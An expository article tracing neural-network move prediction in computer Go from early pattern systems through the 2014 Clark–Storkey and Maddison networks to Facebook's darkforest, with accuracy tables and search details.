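# Neural network move prediction in Go before AlphaGo

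## Computer Go in 2014 and the task of predicting expert moves

Move prediction in Go is the task of guessing which move an expert played in a given position. Programmers worked on it mainly to help Go programs choose which moves to examine more closely. In 2014 and 2015, three research groups trained deep convolutional networks to do it, one at the University of Edinburgh, one at the University of Toronto and Google, and one at Facebook. A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every point of the board, and a deep one stacks many layers of these filters.

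In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank, by four games to one. AlphaGo contained a move-prediction network of the same family as the earlier networks. People who study the pace of AI progress disagree about whether its victories were a sudden break or continued a visible trend, and the answer depends partly on how much those earlier networks could do.

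### The game, and why chess methods failed

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19×19 grid, which has 361 points. Stones never move. Stones of the same colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. The ko rule forbids a move that would recreate the position from the player's previous turn, so the players cannot capture and recapture the same stone endlessly. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who occupies or surrounds more points wins.

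Distant stones can decide a local fight, as in a ladder. The attacker puts a group in atari, the defender adds a stone to gain a second liberty, and the attacker takes one away. These moves repeat in a zigzag across the board. The group dies if it runs into the edge but usually escapes if it meets a friendly stone on the way, so one stone fifteen lines away can determine whether the attacker's first move is good or terrible.

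Chess programs look ahead through the possible moves and replies, then score the positions they reach with a formula called an evaluation function. Neither step works in Go. Wistuba, Schaefers and Platzner (2012), in *Comparison of Bayesian Move Prediction Systems for Computer Go*, estimate that a Go position has about 250 legal moves on average. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, suggest around fifty for chess. On those figures, looking four moves ahead means about 6 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

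The evaluation function was the worse problem. A chess program can judge fairly well who is ahead by adding up the pieces, but counting stones in Go shows very little, because the result depends on which groups will live and which empty areas each side will hold. Wistuba and colleagues note that forty years of research had produced no formula good enough for strong play with conventional search. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) write in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that many researchers had concluded that no program could represent or learn such a function.

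### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spread through computer Go after 2006, gets round the missing formula by playing games to the end, where the rules themselves settle who has won. The program builds a tree of positions by repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree it has built so far, picking one move at each position.
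2. Expansion: when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new position.
3. Rollout: from there it plays one fast game to the end, with random or nearly random moves for both sides.
4. Backup: it adds the result to the record of every move on the path it took.

When time runs out, the program typically plays the move it has tried most often.

The selection step has to divide effort between moves that have done well and moves that the program has hardly tried. The basic rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), picks the move *a* with the highest value of

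W(a)/N(a) + c·√(ln N / N(a))

where N(a) counts the visits to the move, W(a) counts the wins that followed, N counts the visits to the position, and c is a constant that sets the appetite for exploration. Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times and c is 1. Move A has 36 wins in 60 visits, so it scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88. Move B has 5 wins in 10 visits and scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries B next, although A has the better record, because ten games say little about B.

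With 250 candidates at every position, even this rule wastes most of its visits on moves that no competent player would consider. Knowing which moves are likely helps a great deal, and Go programs used such knowledge before deep learning. *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) describes how the program Crazy Stone used a learned move predictor in two places. A small, fast set of patterns made sensible moves more likely in the rollouts. A larger, slower set ranked the legal moves in the tree, and the search considered only the top few. The number of moves considered grew with the logarithm of the number of rollouts, so each additional move took more rollouts to add than the one before.

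Coulom tested the two uses against GNU Go, a free program that relied on hand-written knowledge and conventional search. On the full board, Crazy Stone lost all 192 games without patterns, and all 192 again with patterns only in the rollouts. When the patterns also narrowed the tree, it won 37.5% of its games, and 57.1% with four times the thinking time. Search programs could therefore benefit from a move predictor seven years before anyone had a deep network to use as one. Maddison and colleagues write that by 2014 most recent progress in Go programs had come from better knowledge of this sort, which researchers widely regarded as the main bottleneck.

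### Ranks, ratings and the programs of 2014

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes a ranking system in which beginners start at 30 kyu. Kyu numbers fall as players improve, down to 1 kyu, and then amateur dan numbers rise from 1 to 7. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. Among amateurs, a difference of one rank corresponds roughly to one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board at the start. Professional ranks are much closer together, so the whole scale spans only two or three stones. Ranks also differ between countries and servers, so "5 dan" means little without knowing who awarded it. Programs usually got their ranks from KGS, an online Go server where they played against humans.

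Researchers often use Elo ratings instead to compare programs. A player who leads by D points is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the games, which is about 79% for a lead of 230 points and about 91% for a lead of 400.

Grace estimates from patchy early data that programs had passed the level of human beginners by 1987. By 2014 the best of them were strong amateurs. Zen, a commercial Japanese program, reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, and Crazy Stone reached 6 dan there in March 2014. Both had beaten well-known professionals, but only with four handicap stones. In a 2014 match without handicap stones, the German 6 dan amateur Franz-Jozef Dickhut lost the first game to Crazy Stone by a point and a half but won the match.

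The programs that researchers could download and test against were weaker, or at least ran on weaker machines. Clark and Storkey put GNU Go at 6 to 8 kyu and Fuego, an open-source MCTS program, at 2 to 3 kyu when it had ten seconds a move and two processor threads. Fuego had won a major computer tournament in 2010, so this low rating shows how much the strength of an MCTS program depends on time and hardware. Researchers also commonly tested against Pachi, another open-source MCTS program. A result against either Fuego or Pachi is hard to interpret without knowing how many rollouts the program was allowed.

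### Move prediction as a classification problem

A move predictor takes a position and picks one of the board's 361 points. This makes the task a classification problem, like identifying which of 361 kinds of object appears in a photograph. A neural network receives the position as a stack of feature planes, each a 19×19 grid of numbers that gives one fact about every point. For instance, one plane has a 1 wherever the player to move has a stone and a 0 elsewhere. Other planes mark the opponent's stones, the groups with only one liberty, or the point that the ko rule forbids.

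The network computes a score z for every point, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(361))

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, A, B and C, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which add up to 11.21, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. If the expert played B, the prediction is a miss for top-1 accuracy, which is the share of test positions in which the predictor's first choice is the expert's move, but a hit for top-2 accuracy, which allows two guesses.

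Training raises the logarithm of the network's probability for the expert's move. Here that is ln 0.24, or about −1.42, and a perfect prediction would give 0. To increase it fastest, B's score should rise in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76, while A's and C's should fall in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.66 and 0.10. A full step of that size changes the scores to 1.34, 1.76 and 0.00 and raises B's probability to 0.55. In a real network, training changes the scores indirectly, by making small adjustments to the weights that produce them over millions of positions. The hope is that these weights will also predict expert moves in positions the network has never seen.

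Training the network requires no explanation of why a move was good. It also doesn't reward winning, so a network that learns an expert's bad habits scores as well as one that learns the good ones.

### Predictors before the deep networks

Van der Werf, Uiterwijk and colleagues took an early neural approach in *Local Move Prediction in Go* (2003). They compressed hand-built features of the area around a candidate move and trained a small network to predict whether an expert would have played there. They rated its local predictions as comparable to those of strong kyu players.

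*Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go* (Stern, Herbrich and Graepel, 2006) used stored patterns of stones to predict expert moves. The program processed 181,000 professional games and recorded the exact arrangement of stones around each expert move, in fourteen nested sizes up to the whole board. It kept the 12 million patterns that appeared at least twice and learned a value for each. To predict a move, it found the largest stored pattern that matched at each legal point and ranked the points by the values of those patterns. In the first 30 moves, it often matched the entire board and usually ranked the expert's move first. Later in the game, only small patterns matched, and its accuracy fell.

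Coulom used only 652 games and 16,780 shapes, and got a slightly better result by combining shapes with tactical facts. The method treats each position as a contest that the expert's move won against every other legal move. Each feature of a move has a strength, modelled in the same way as a player's strength in the Elo rating system, and the strength of a move is the product of the strengths of its features. For example, rescuing a group that has just come under atari multiplies a move's strength by 11.37, and lying close to the opponent's last move multiplies it by up to 4.32. The probability of a move is its strength divided by the total strength of all legal moves. This is the softmax again, because taking the logarithm of a move's strength gives a score z that is the sum of its feature ratings. The deep networks kept the softmax output but replaced the sum with many layers of learned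 filters.

Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had already tried a shallow convolutional network in 2008, with fifteen 7×7 filters in its first layer and a single 5×5 filter in its second. In 2013 Martin Wistuba and Lars Schmidt-Thieme returned to hand-built features but let them interact, so that two features together could count for more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The figures below for 2003, 2008 and 2013 are those reported by Clark and Storkey.

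| Year | Predictor | Test games | Top-1 accuracy | Playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | van der Werf and colleagues | professional | 25% | lost consistently to GNU Go |
| 2006 | Stern and colleagues | professional | 34% | about 10–15 kyu, by players' estimates |
| 2007 | Coulom | strong players on KGS | 34.9% | "terribly weak" |
| 2008 | Sutskever and Nair | professional | 34.6%; 37% for several networks combined | no reasonable level |
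| 2013 | Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme | strong players on KGS | 40.9% | not strong |

The published accuracies are hard to compare because the test games, amounts of training data and inputs differ. The previous move is an especially important input, because experts often reply close to it. Without it, the accuracy of one of Sutskever and Nair's networks fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. When Wistuba and colleagues trained several systems on the same 10,000 KGS games with the same features, Coulom's method reached 37.9%, an extended version of Stern's reached 37.4%, and counting how often each pattern won gave 30.2%. Small gaps between published figures are therefore weak evidence of which method was better. Progress over the decade was slow, and some of it came from data and features.

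Strong players often disagree about the best move, so 100% is not the right benchmark for prediction accuracy. Maddison and colleagues had Aja Huang, a 6 dan player, guess the moves in a sample of KGS positions, and he got 52% right, plus or minus about six points. This result suggests that Stern and colleagues were too generous when they earlier judged 34% comparable with strong human performance.

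### Why good predictors played badly

Top-1 accuracy is an average over positions, but the result of a Go game depends more on a player's worst moves than on the average one. Clark and Storkey point out that a program could match experts half the time and still be a terrible player if its other moves were bad enough. If a predictor made a losing blunder on only one move in fifty, it would have about a 13% chance of avoiding such blunders over the hundred or so moves that one side plays in a game.

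The blunders also come in fights, where they do the most damage. Players who tried the program of Stern and colleagues found it quite strong in the opening, where standard sequences prevail, but weaker in fights that required reading out the consequences. A stored pattern of nearby stones cannot show whether a ladder works if the stone that decides it is on the other side of the board. Coulom similarly wrote that Crazy Stone's predictor mixed good-looking moves with huge blunders.

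A predictor trained on expert games also encounters unfamiliar positions when it plays, because its own mistakes and those of a weaker opponent lead to positions that experts seldom reach. A tendency to play near the previous move makes this problem worse, because that move may not be worth answering. Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of their network's input partly for this reason.

The program Aya shows that a good predictor of expert moves could still play badly without search. Maddison and colleagues list its prediction accuracy as 38.8%, among the best of its day, and its win rate against GNU Go as 6%. The win rate must be for the predictor playing without search, because Aya with MCTS was a 3 dan player and would have beaten GNU Go almost every time. Nearly all of Aya's playing strength therefore came from using search to check the predictor's suggested moves.

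## The two papers of December 2014: Clark and Storkey, and Maddison and colleagues

In December 2014, two groups independently reported networks that usually beat GNU Go without any search. These were raw networks, meaning that they played whichever move they rated highest. Both groups trained their networks only to predict expert moves, as earlier researchers had, but used many more layers.

### An eight-layer network trained on one graphics processor

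Clark and Storkey gave their network eight feature planes. Three show the stones of the player to move, sorted by whether their group has one, two, or at least three liberties. Three more do the same for the opponent's stones, and the seventh marks any point that the ko rule forbids. The eighth has 1s off the board and 0s on it. Filters centred near the edge cover points off the board, which programmers usually fill with zeros. The eighth plane distinguishes these from empty points, which are also represented by zeros.

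Seven convolutional layers process these planes, with 7×7 filters in the first layer and 5×5 filters in the others. The eighth layer is fully connected, so each move's score can depend on every point on the board. During training, Clark and Storkey removed illegal moves before applying the softmax, so the network did not have to learn the rules about them.

Clark and Storkey also built the symmetry of the board into the network. If a Go position is reflected or rotated, the best move moves with it. They therefore forced each filter to be symmetrical about its horizontal, vertical and diagonal axes, so that a 5×5 filter has only 6 independent weights instead of 25. They tied the weights of the last layer in a similar way. The alternative, training on all eight versions of every position, would have taken almost a month instead of four days.

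To measure what each choice contributed, they trained a smaller, five-layer network several times, leaving out a different one each time. The test positions came from GoGoD (Games of Go on Disk), a collection of professional games.

| Left out | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.77% |
| Edge plane | 36.81% |
| Ko plane | 36.55% |
| Removal of illegal moves in training | 36.31% |
| Liberty counts | 35.65% |
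| Reflection tying | 34.95% |
| All of these | 33.45% |

Reflection tying helped most, followed by the liberty counts. The edge plane did not change top-1 accuracy but slightly raised the average probability the network assigned to the expert's move.

Clark and Storkey then trained the full network twice, once on GoGoD and once on games between strong KGS players. Each run used about 14.7 million positions and took roughly four days on a single graphics processor (GPU). Top-1 accuracy reached 41.1% on GoGoD and 44.4% on KGS. The conference version, *Training Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2015), gives the same figures.

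The two networks won between 85% and 91% of their games against GNU Go, depending on the training games and the scoring rules. Against Fuego, which had ten seconds a move, they won 12% and 14%. On the Elo scale, these results put the network trained on professional games about 330 points above GNU Go and 315 below Fuego. That fits Clark and Storkey's estimate of 4 to 5 kyu, which is between the ranks they gave GNU Go and Fuego.

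The small test network predicted only 36.8% of professional moves, fewer than some older systems had on their own test games, but it still won about 70% of its games against GNU Go. Aya's predictor had won only 6%, despite a higher accuracy of 38.8%. Clark and Storkey thought that leaving out the previous moves had probably helped, because the network had to judge the stones on the board.

### Twelve layers, 36 planes and 50 GPUs

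Maddison and colleagues worked on a larger scale. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 KGS games and kept 2 million of them for testing. They trained 50 copies of the network in parallel, each on its own GPU, before a final stage of training on one GPU.

Maddison and colleagues' network had 36 feature planes. Seven give the colours of the stones and the liberties of their groups. Fifteen describe the consequences of a move at each point: how many stones it would capture, how many liberties it would leave, whether it is legal, and whether it would capture a group in a ladder. A small search computes the ladder plane before the network runs, so the network does not have to compute ladders itself. Five planes record how many turns ago someone played at each point, and the last nine give the player's rank.

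KGS supplied more games by lower dan players than by higher ones, so a network trained on all of them without rank as an input would mostly imitate the weaker players. Training only on the strongest players would have discarded most of the data. The rank planes let the network learn from all the games and then predict what a 9 dan player would do. When Maddison and colleagues set the rank to 1 dan, the network won 49.2% of its games against a fixed ten-layer opponent. Setting the rank to 9 dan raised the win rate to 67.9%, a gain of about 135 Elo points with no change to the network's weights.

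They also trained networks of different sizes and played each one against GNU Go:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Top-1 accuracy | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy increased by less than 18 percentage points, while the results against GNU Go improved by nearly 1,200 Elo points. Widening the network brought the largest single improvement, but adding layers also lets it use stones farther from each move. A 5×5 filter reaches two intersections in each direction, and every 3×3 layer after it reaches one further. A three-layer network therefore judges a move mainly from stones within four or five intersections of it, while a twelve-layer network can take in most of the board.

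The best network's accuracy was slightly higher than Aja Huang's 52%, but within the margin of error of his score. When Maddison and colleagues discussed the paper on the Computer-go mailing list, David Silver mentioned that Huang had been tired when he took the test. The network matched a 6 dan player at prediction, but its results against search programs show that it did not play as well as one. MoGo, in this table, was the first strong MCTS program.

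| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Raw network's wins |
|---|---|---|
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

The network matched Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, so the abstract's claim that it matched a state-of-the-art search program is true at that setting. At 100,000 rollouts, Pachi won 89% of the games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives Pachi's KGS rank as 2 dan, so the raw network was still some way below the strong amateur programs of its day.

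Maddison and colleagues' network was clearly stronger than Clark and Storkey's, however. The Fuego results in the table come from a newer, stronger version than the one Clark and Storkey used. Against the older version, Maddison and colleagues' network won 33% of games at ten seconds a move, even though Fuego ran on a faster machine. Huang put the difference between the two networks at 220 to 310 Elo points.

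### Should the network have symmetry built in?

Reflection tying had been the most useful of Clark and Storkey's design choices, so Maddison and colleagues tried forcing symmetry on their filters. In a three-layer network, this raised accuracy from 43.3% to 44.3%. In a six-layer network with more filters, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 49.4%, and they left the constraint out of their final design.

The two groups handled their training data differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. Clark and Storkey showed the network each position in one orientation, so only the tied weights gave it information about symmetry. Maddison and colleagues picked one of the eight orientations at random each time they used a position. This didn't lengthen each pass through the data, and a large enough network could learn the symmetry from the examples. Hugh Perkins suggested another reason on the mailing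 list, that a symmetrical 3×3 filter may have too few independent weights to recognise much. It has only three, half as many as a symmetrical 5×5 filter.

Silver and colleagues later wrote that symmetrical filters hurt larger networks because they prevent the middle layers from detecting asymmetric patterns. They cited the earlier paper for this, but a drop of 0.2 points in one comparison is weak evidence. The experiment does show that the benefit disappeared as the network grew.

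### How much of the accuracy came from knowing the previous moves?

Clark and Storkey deliberately left out move history. Apart from ko, the best move depends on the stones on the board, not the order in which they were played, and Clark and Storkey wanted to know whether a network could judge the position itself. Maddison and colleagues included move history but did not measure its effect.

Programmers on the mailing list disagreed about whether a predictor should use the previous move as an input. Huang defended the practice, saying that Go is very much about answering the opponent's last move locally. Stefan Kaitschick called the information "a kind of self-delusion" and expected a predictor that did well without it to be more robust, even if it was less accurate. Petr Baudiš, one of Pachi's authors, pointed out that human players also rely on the previous move when they read out a sequence.

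Silver and colleagues provided better evidence when they tested the inputs of AlphaGo's policy network, which predicts moves. They trained networks of the same design on 4, 12, 20 and 48 input planes and played each against the 48-plane version, first using the networks alone and then using each to guide AlphaGo's search.

| Planes | Information included | Top-1 accuracy | Raw wins | Wins with search |
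|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Stone colours and a constant plane | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | Also turns since each move | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | Also liberties | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 | Also captures, ladders and other tactical facts | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Move history improved prediction more than any other input but improved raw play the least. It added 7.1 points of accuracy but raised the raw win rate only from 25% to 30%, or about 45 Elo points. The liberty and tactical planes together added 0.7 points of accuracy and about 147 Elo points. Some of the smaller differences in win rate could be due to chance.

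Much of the gap between 44.4% and 55.2% may therefore reflect the networks' inputs rather than their playing skill. AlphaGo's four-plane network was deeper than Clark and Storkey's and trained on nearly twice as many positions, yet without move history it scored only about three percentage points higher on KGS games. Silver had guessed in 2014 that Clark and Storkey's network would score close to 50% if it had the last move as an input. The games against GNU Go also support this explanation, since Clark and Storkey's network, with 44.4% accuracy, won about as often as the six-layer network of Maddison and colleagues, with 51.2%. Top-1 accuracy is a good guide to strength only among networks with the same inputs.

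This suggests that most of the advantage of 220 to 310 Elo points came from the larger network, the additional data, and the tactical and rank planes.

Move history was much more valuable inside a search, where it raised the win rate from 15% to 34%, or by about 185 Elo points. In *Trying to understand AlphaZero and LC0*, Cosmo Bobak answers a forum question from Hoffmann by quoting an explanation from David Wu, who wrote the later Go program KataGo. Wu argues that a search most needs accurate predictions along the line in which both sides play well, where the network's assumption that the previous moves were good is correct. After a blunder the assumption is false, but the search only has to play well enough to refute the blunder. Wu was describing networks that learn from a search program's games, though his argument also seems to apply to networks that learn from experts. If he is right,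 Clark and Storkey had good reason to distrust move history for a network playing without search, but it would have helped a network that guides one.

Hand-made tactical inputs also remained somewhat useful. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on KataGo, reports that Go-specific inputs and a few minor optimisations made learning about 1.55 times as efficient.

### From ten candidate moves to a search

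For a search program, having the right move near the top of the network's list matters more than having it first. The twelve-layer network of Maddison and colleagues ranked the expert's move among its top ten choices in 94% of positions. Keeping only ten moves at each turn cuts the 3.9 billion possible sequences of four moves to 10,000. If the network's misses are independent, the chance that all four expert moves are kept is 0.94⁴, or about 78%.

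That greatly reduces the search, but the risk of discarding an expert move grows with depth. Over ten moves, the chance of keeping every expert move falls to about 54%. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because some fights are hard to predict for many moves in a row. Clark and Storkey found that their network sometimes ranked the expert's move below fortieth, and they doubted that a human expert given forty guesses would ever miss it. It is safer to use the network's probabilities to choose which moves the search tries first, without ruling out the rest.

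Speed was the main obstacle to combining the network with search. The twelve-layer network took 0.15 seconds to process a batch of 128 positions, and in that time the search could finish about 7,000 rollouts. Maddison and colleagues therefore ran the two in parallel, so that the search did not have to wait. The search collected new positions as it added them to its tree, sent them to the GPU once it had 128, and carried on with ordinary MCTS. When the network's probabilities came back, the program attached them to the waiting positions and used them to guide the search towards moves with higher probabilities.

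This combined program won 86.7% of its games against the raw network when it used 100,000 rollouts a move, an advantage of about 325 Elo points. With 10,000 rollouts it won 67.6%. Hiroshi Yamashita, the author of Aya, thought 67.6% was low and asked on the mailing list whether the rollouts were weak. Huang confirmed that they were very simple. The delay may also have mattered, because at the search's reported speed of 47,000 rollouts a second, 10,000 rollouts take about a fifth of a second, hardly longer than the wait for a single batch.

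The experiment shows that search made the network stronger, but not how much the network improved the search, because Maddison and colleagues did not report games against the same MCTS program without the network. They also did not report results for the combination against Pachi or Crazy Stone. Silver told the list that they had approval to release only the material in the paper.

### Weaknesses and next steps

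Clark and Storkey's network could not determine when to pass, so they made it pass whenever its opponent did. The network's predictions were least accurate in the middle game, when the fighting is most complicated. Maddison and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group would live or die. MCTS handles this well because its rollouts continue until the group has survived or been captured. Maddison and colleagues concluded that the two methods were largely complementary.

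Both teams expected larger networks to do better. Clark and Storkey had found that extra depth and extra filters almost always raised accuracy. Maddison and colleagues' ten-layer network was only half a percentage point more accurate on its training positions than on new ones, so it was not just memorising games. Clark and Storkey called combining networks with MCTS the most obvious next step and proposed running a network on a GPU alongside the search, which Maddison and colleagues had already begun to do. Clark and Storkey thought such a program could surpass the existing ones, and also suggested reinforcement learning, in which a program improves from the results of its own play.

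Clark and Storkey's paper quickly drew outside attention. According to the American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014), MIT Technology Review responded by announcing that one of the last bastions of human mastery over computers was about to fall. The methods also did not require a large laboratory. Perkins estimated on the mailing list that renting enough GPU time to train Clark and Storkey's network would cost about $125.

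Go programmers were excited but less unanimous. Yamashita thought that combining the new network with MCTS and better rollouts would produce a contender for the strongest program. Hideki Kato replied that prior knowledge helped only a little and that MCTS programs could not reach the next stage until their simulations became more accurate. In January 2015 Jonas Kahn asked whether anyone had trained a convolutional network to predict the winner, rather than the next move, from a position. Darren Cook suspected that networks were good for proposing moves and MCTS for working out the score. Kaitschick wrote more bluntly that the core lesson of MCTS was to "take your hands off that evaluation button".

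## Facebook's darkforest, 2015 to early 2016

In mid-2015 Yuandong Tian, a computer vision researcher at Facebook who had never worked on Go programs, began building one with Yan Zhu of Rutgers University. They trained three networks that played without search, darkforest, darkfores1 and darkfores2, which earned ranks against human players on KGS. They then added search to the best of these to make darkfmcts3, one of the strongest programs of its day. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes all four programs. Tian and Zhu posted the paper in November 2015 and revised it in February 2016, by which time the programs were much stronger.

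### A wider network that predicts three moves

The networks have twelve layers, like the best network of Maddison and colleagues, but 384 filters in nearly every layer instead of 128. The number of weights between two layers grows with the square of the number of filters, so each layer has about nine times as many weights.

The standard input has 21 planes, which show the stones and empty points, the liberties of each group, the ko point, a player's rank, and how long each stone has been on the board. To focus the network on recent fighting, the value for a stone's age decays from 1 to 0.37 over ten turns. An extended set of 25 planes adds the edge of the board, the distance from the centre, and which player's stones are nearer to each point. Tian and Zhu left out the lookahead that Maddison and colleagues had used to compute captures and ladders for the network.

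The main novelty was the training target. The network has three softmax outputs, one for the next move, one for the opponent's reply and one for the move after that. It computes all three from the current position, so it has to predict the reply without knowing which move the opponent is answering. If the players in the training game continued with moves *a*, *b* and *c*, training raises

ln p₁(a) + ln p₂(b) + ln p₃(c)

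When the network plays, it uses only p₁. The other two outputs matter because they affect what the shared layers learn.

Tian and Zhu chose this design because they wanted the network to learn a plan instead of a single move, and because they expected three targets to provide more information for training than one. As evidence, they measured the average size of the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the network, in different layers. In the eleventh layer, it was 2.41 times as large with three targets as with one. The ratio was 1.37 in the fifth layer and 1.18 in the first. They inferred that the adjustments from the three targets partly cancel in the early layers, presumably leaving the most important part.

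The measurement fits that explanation but doesn't establish it. Three unrelated adjustments of equal size would add up to about 1.73 times the size of one, so a ratio of 1.18 could mean that the adjustments partly cancel. It could also mean that the two extra outputs have little influence on the early layers.

The playing results are better evidence. Against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts a move, networks trained to predict two or three moves won 10 to 15 percentage points more often than networks trained to predict one. Each win rate came from 300 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Predicting more moves brought diminishing returns. Developers later trained large language models to predict several words ahead for similar reasons.

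Top-1 accuracy was levelling off while playing strength was still rising quickly. The 384-filter network reached 57.1%, compared with 55.2% for Maddison and colleagues' network. Widening it to 512 filters raised accuracy only to 57.3%, and networks with 16 or 17 layers did slightly worse than those with 12.

### The three raw networks and their ranks

The table gives results against Pachi and Fuego at 100,000 rollouts a move, with the network of Maddison and colleagues for comparison.

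| Network | Training games | Planes | Moves predicted | Wins against Pachi | Wins against Fuego | KGS rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison and colleagues | KGS | 36 | 1 | 11.0% | 12.5% | none |
| darkforest | KGS | 21 | 1 | 27.3% | 56.7% | 1 kyu to 1 dan |
| darkfores1 | professional | 25 | 3 | 59.0% | 78.0% | 2 dan |
| darkfores2 | professional | 25 | 3 | 72.6% | 89.7% | 3 dan |

Tian and Zhu made darkfores2 by training darkfores1 further with a tuned learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The first two networks had used a constant rate.

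The Fuego column probably exaggerates the progress since 2014. Between the first two rows, the improvement is about 190 Elo points against Pachi but 385 against Fuego, perhaps because the two groups used different versions of Fuego.

The ranks are more informative because they come from games against people. Clark and Storkey could only estimate a rank of 4 to 5 kyu from games against other programs. darkforest went online on 31 August 2015 and played about 2,000 games over the following months. It won 90.5% of its games against players ranked 5 to 2 kyu, 55.8% against 1 dan players and 47.1% against 3 dan players. darkfores2 once beat a 6 dan player three times in a row. The programs used rollouts at the end of a game to work out which stones were dead and whether to resign, but not to choose moves.

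In the November 2015 version of their paper, Tian and Zhu rated their raw network at 1 to 2 dan, based on unranked games. They put darkfores2, which reached 3 dan, online after the conference's submission deadline and added it to the paper in a revision.

### Which change made the networks stronger?

Tian and Zhu present the rise in win rate against Pachi from 11.0% to 72.6% as the result of careful training, especially predicting several moves. But darkfores2 also differed from Maddison and colleagues' network in width, training games, input planes and learning rate. In the abstract, Tian and Zhu describe darkforest as relying on long-term prediction, although the network of that name predicted only one move and still won 27.3% of its games against Pachi.

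A control experiment by Tian and Zhu helps separate these causes. They trained a network with 144 filters per layer, giving it about as many weights as Maddison and colleagues' network. Against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts, it won 43.3% of 300 games when Pachi pondered (kept searching during its opponent's turn) and 55.7% when it did not. Maddison and colleagues had reported 47.4% without mentioning pondering, so the two groups' networks were about equally strong at similar size.

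Under the same conditions, with pondering on, darkforest won 71.5% of its games. If the small network was otherwise similar, the extra width was worth about 200 Elo points. Darkfores1 won 88.7%, a gain of about another 200 points. Based on Tian and Zhu's measurements, predicting several moves would account for 100 to 160 of these. The extended planes made little difference. Training on professional games may have helped, since Tian and Zhu thought amateur games were noisier, but they found that a network trained on KGS games became about as strong after fine-tuning. Tuning the learning rate then raised the win rate to 94.3%, a gain of about 130 points.

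These estimates are rough because the experiments changed more than one thing at a time, but they suggest that width contributed at least as much as the new target. Width was also the easiest improvement to foresee, because Maddison and colleagues had already shown that wider networks played better. Tian and Zhu trained each network for about two weeks on a single machine with four GPUs, so the extra width did not require a large cluster.

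### Adding search: darkfmcts3

Tian and Zhu's search could finish 16,000 rollouts a second, while their network needed 0.2 seconds to evaluate 128 positions on four GPUs. That is about 25 rollouts in the time the network took to evaluate one position. Maddison and colleagues used an asynchronous search, which did not wait for the network. This kept the search fast, but it explored some positions without the network's guidance, and nobody could tell from the number of rollouts how many positions the network had evaluated.

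Tian and Zhu made their search synchronous, so that it waits for the network before adding moves to the tree. For each new position, the program does the following:

1. The network gives every move a probability.
2. The program lists the moves from the most probable downwards. It stops when their probabilities add up to more than 0.8, or when it reaches a fixed limit.
3. A rollout from the position uses small patterns and simple tactical rules, modelled on Pachi's, to reach a result.
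4. On later visits, the UCT rule chooses among the listed moves.

Suppose the limit is three and the network gives its top moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.15. The program keeps all three, but UCT doesn't use their probabilities, even though the first is more than three times as likely as the last. If the top move has a probability of 0.85, the program keeps only that one. Keeping a single move makes sense when a reply is forced, and requiring at least two candidates made the program much weaker. The network only proposes moves, so estimates of who is winning come entirely from the rollouts.

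With 1,000 rollouts and up to 20 candidate moves, the search version of darkforest won 84.8% of its games against the raw network. Maddison and colleagues had needed 100,000 rollouts for a similar 86.7%, although Tian and Zhu warn that differences between the systems make the figures hard to compare. Lowering the limit to three candidates raised the win rate to 91.6%. A limit of two did even better against the raw network but worse on KGS, presumably because human opponents more often found moves the search had left out.

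Search helped the stronger networks less. With the same 1,000 rollouts and three candidates, darkfores2 won only 79.2% of games against its raw version. With 5,000 rollouts and up to five candidates, it won all 250 games against Pachi at 10,000 rollouts. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the raw network had already won 94.3% of games against Pachi with pondering on, and Tian and Zhu switched pondering off for the 250 games.

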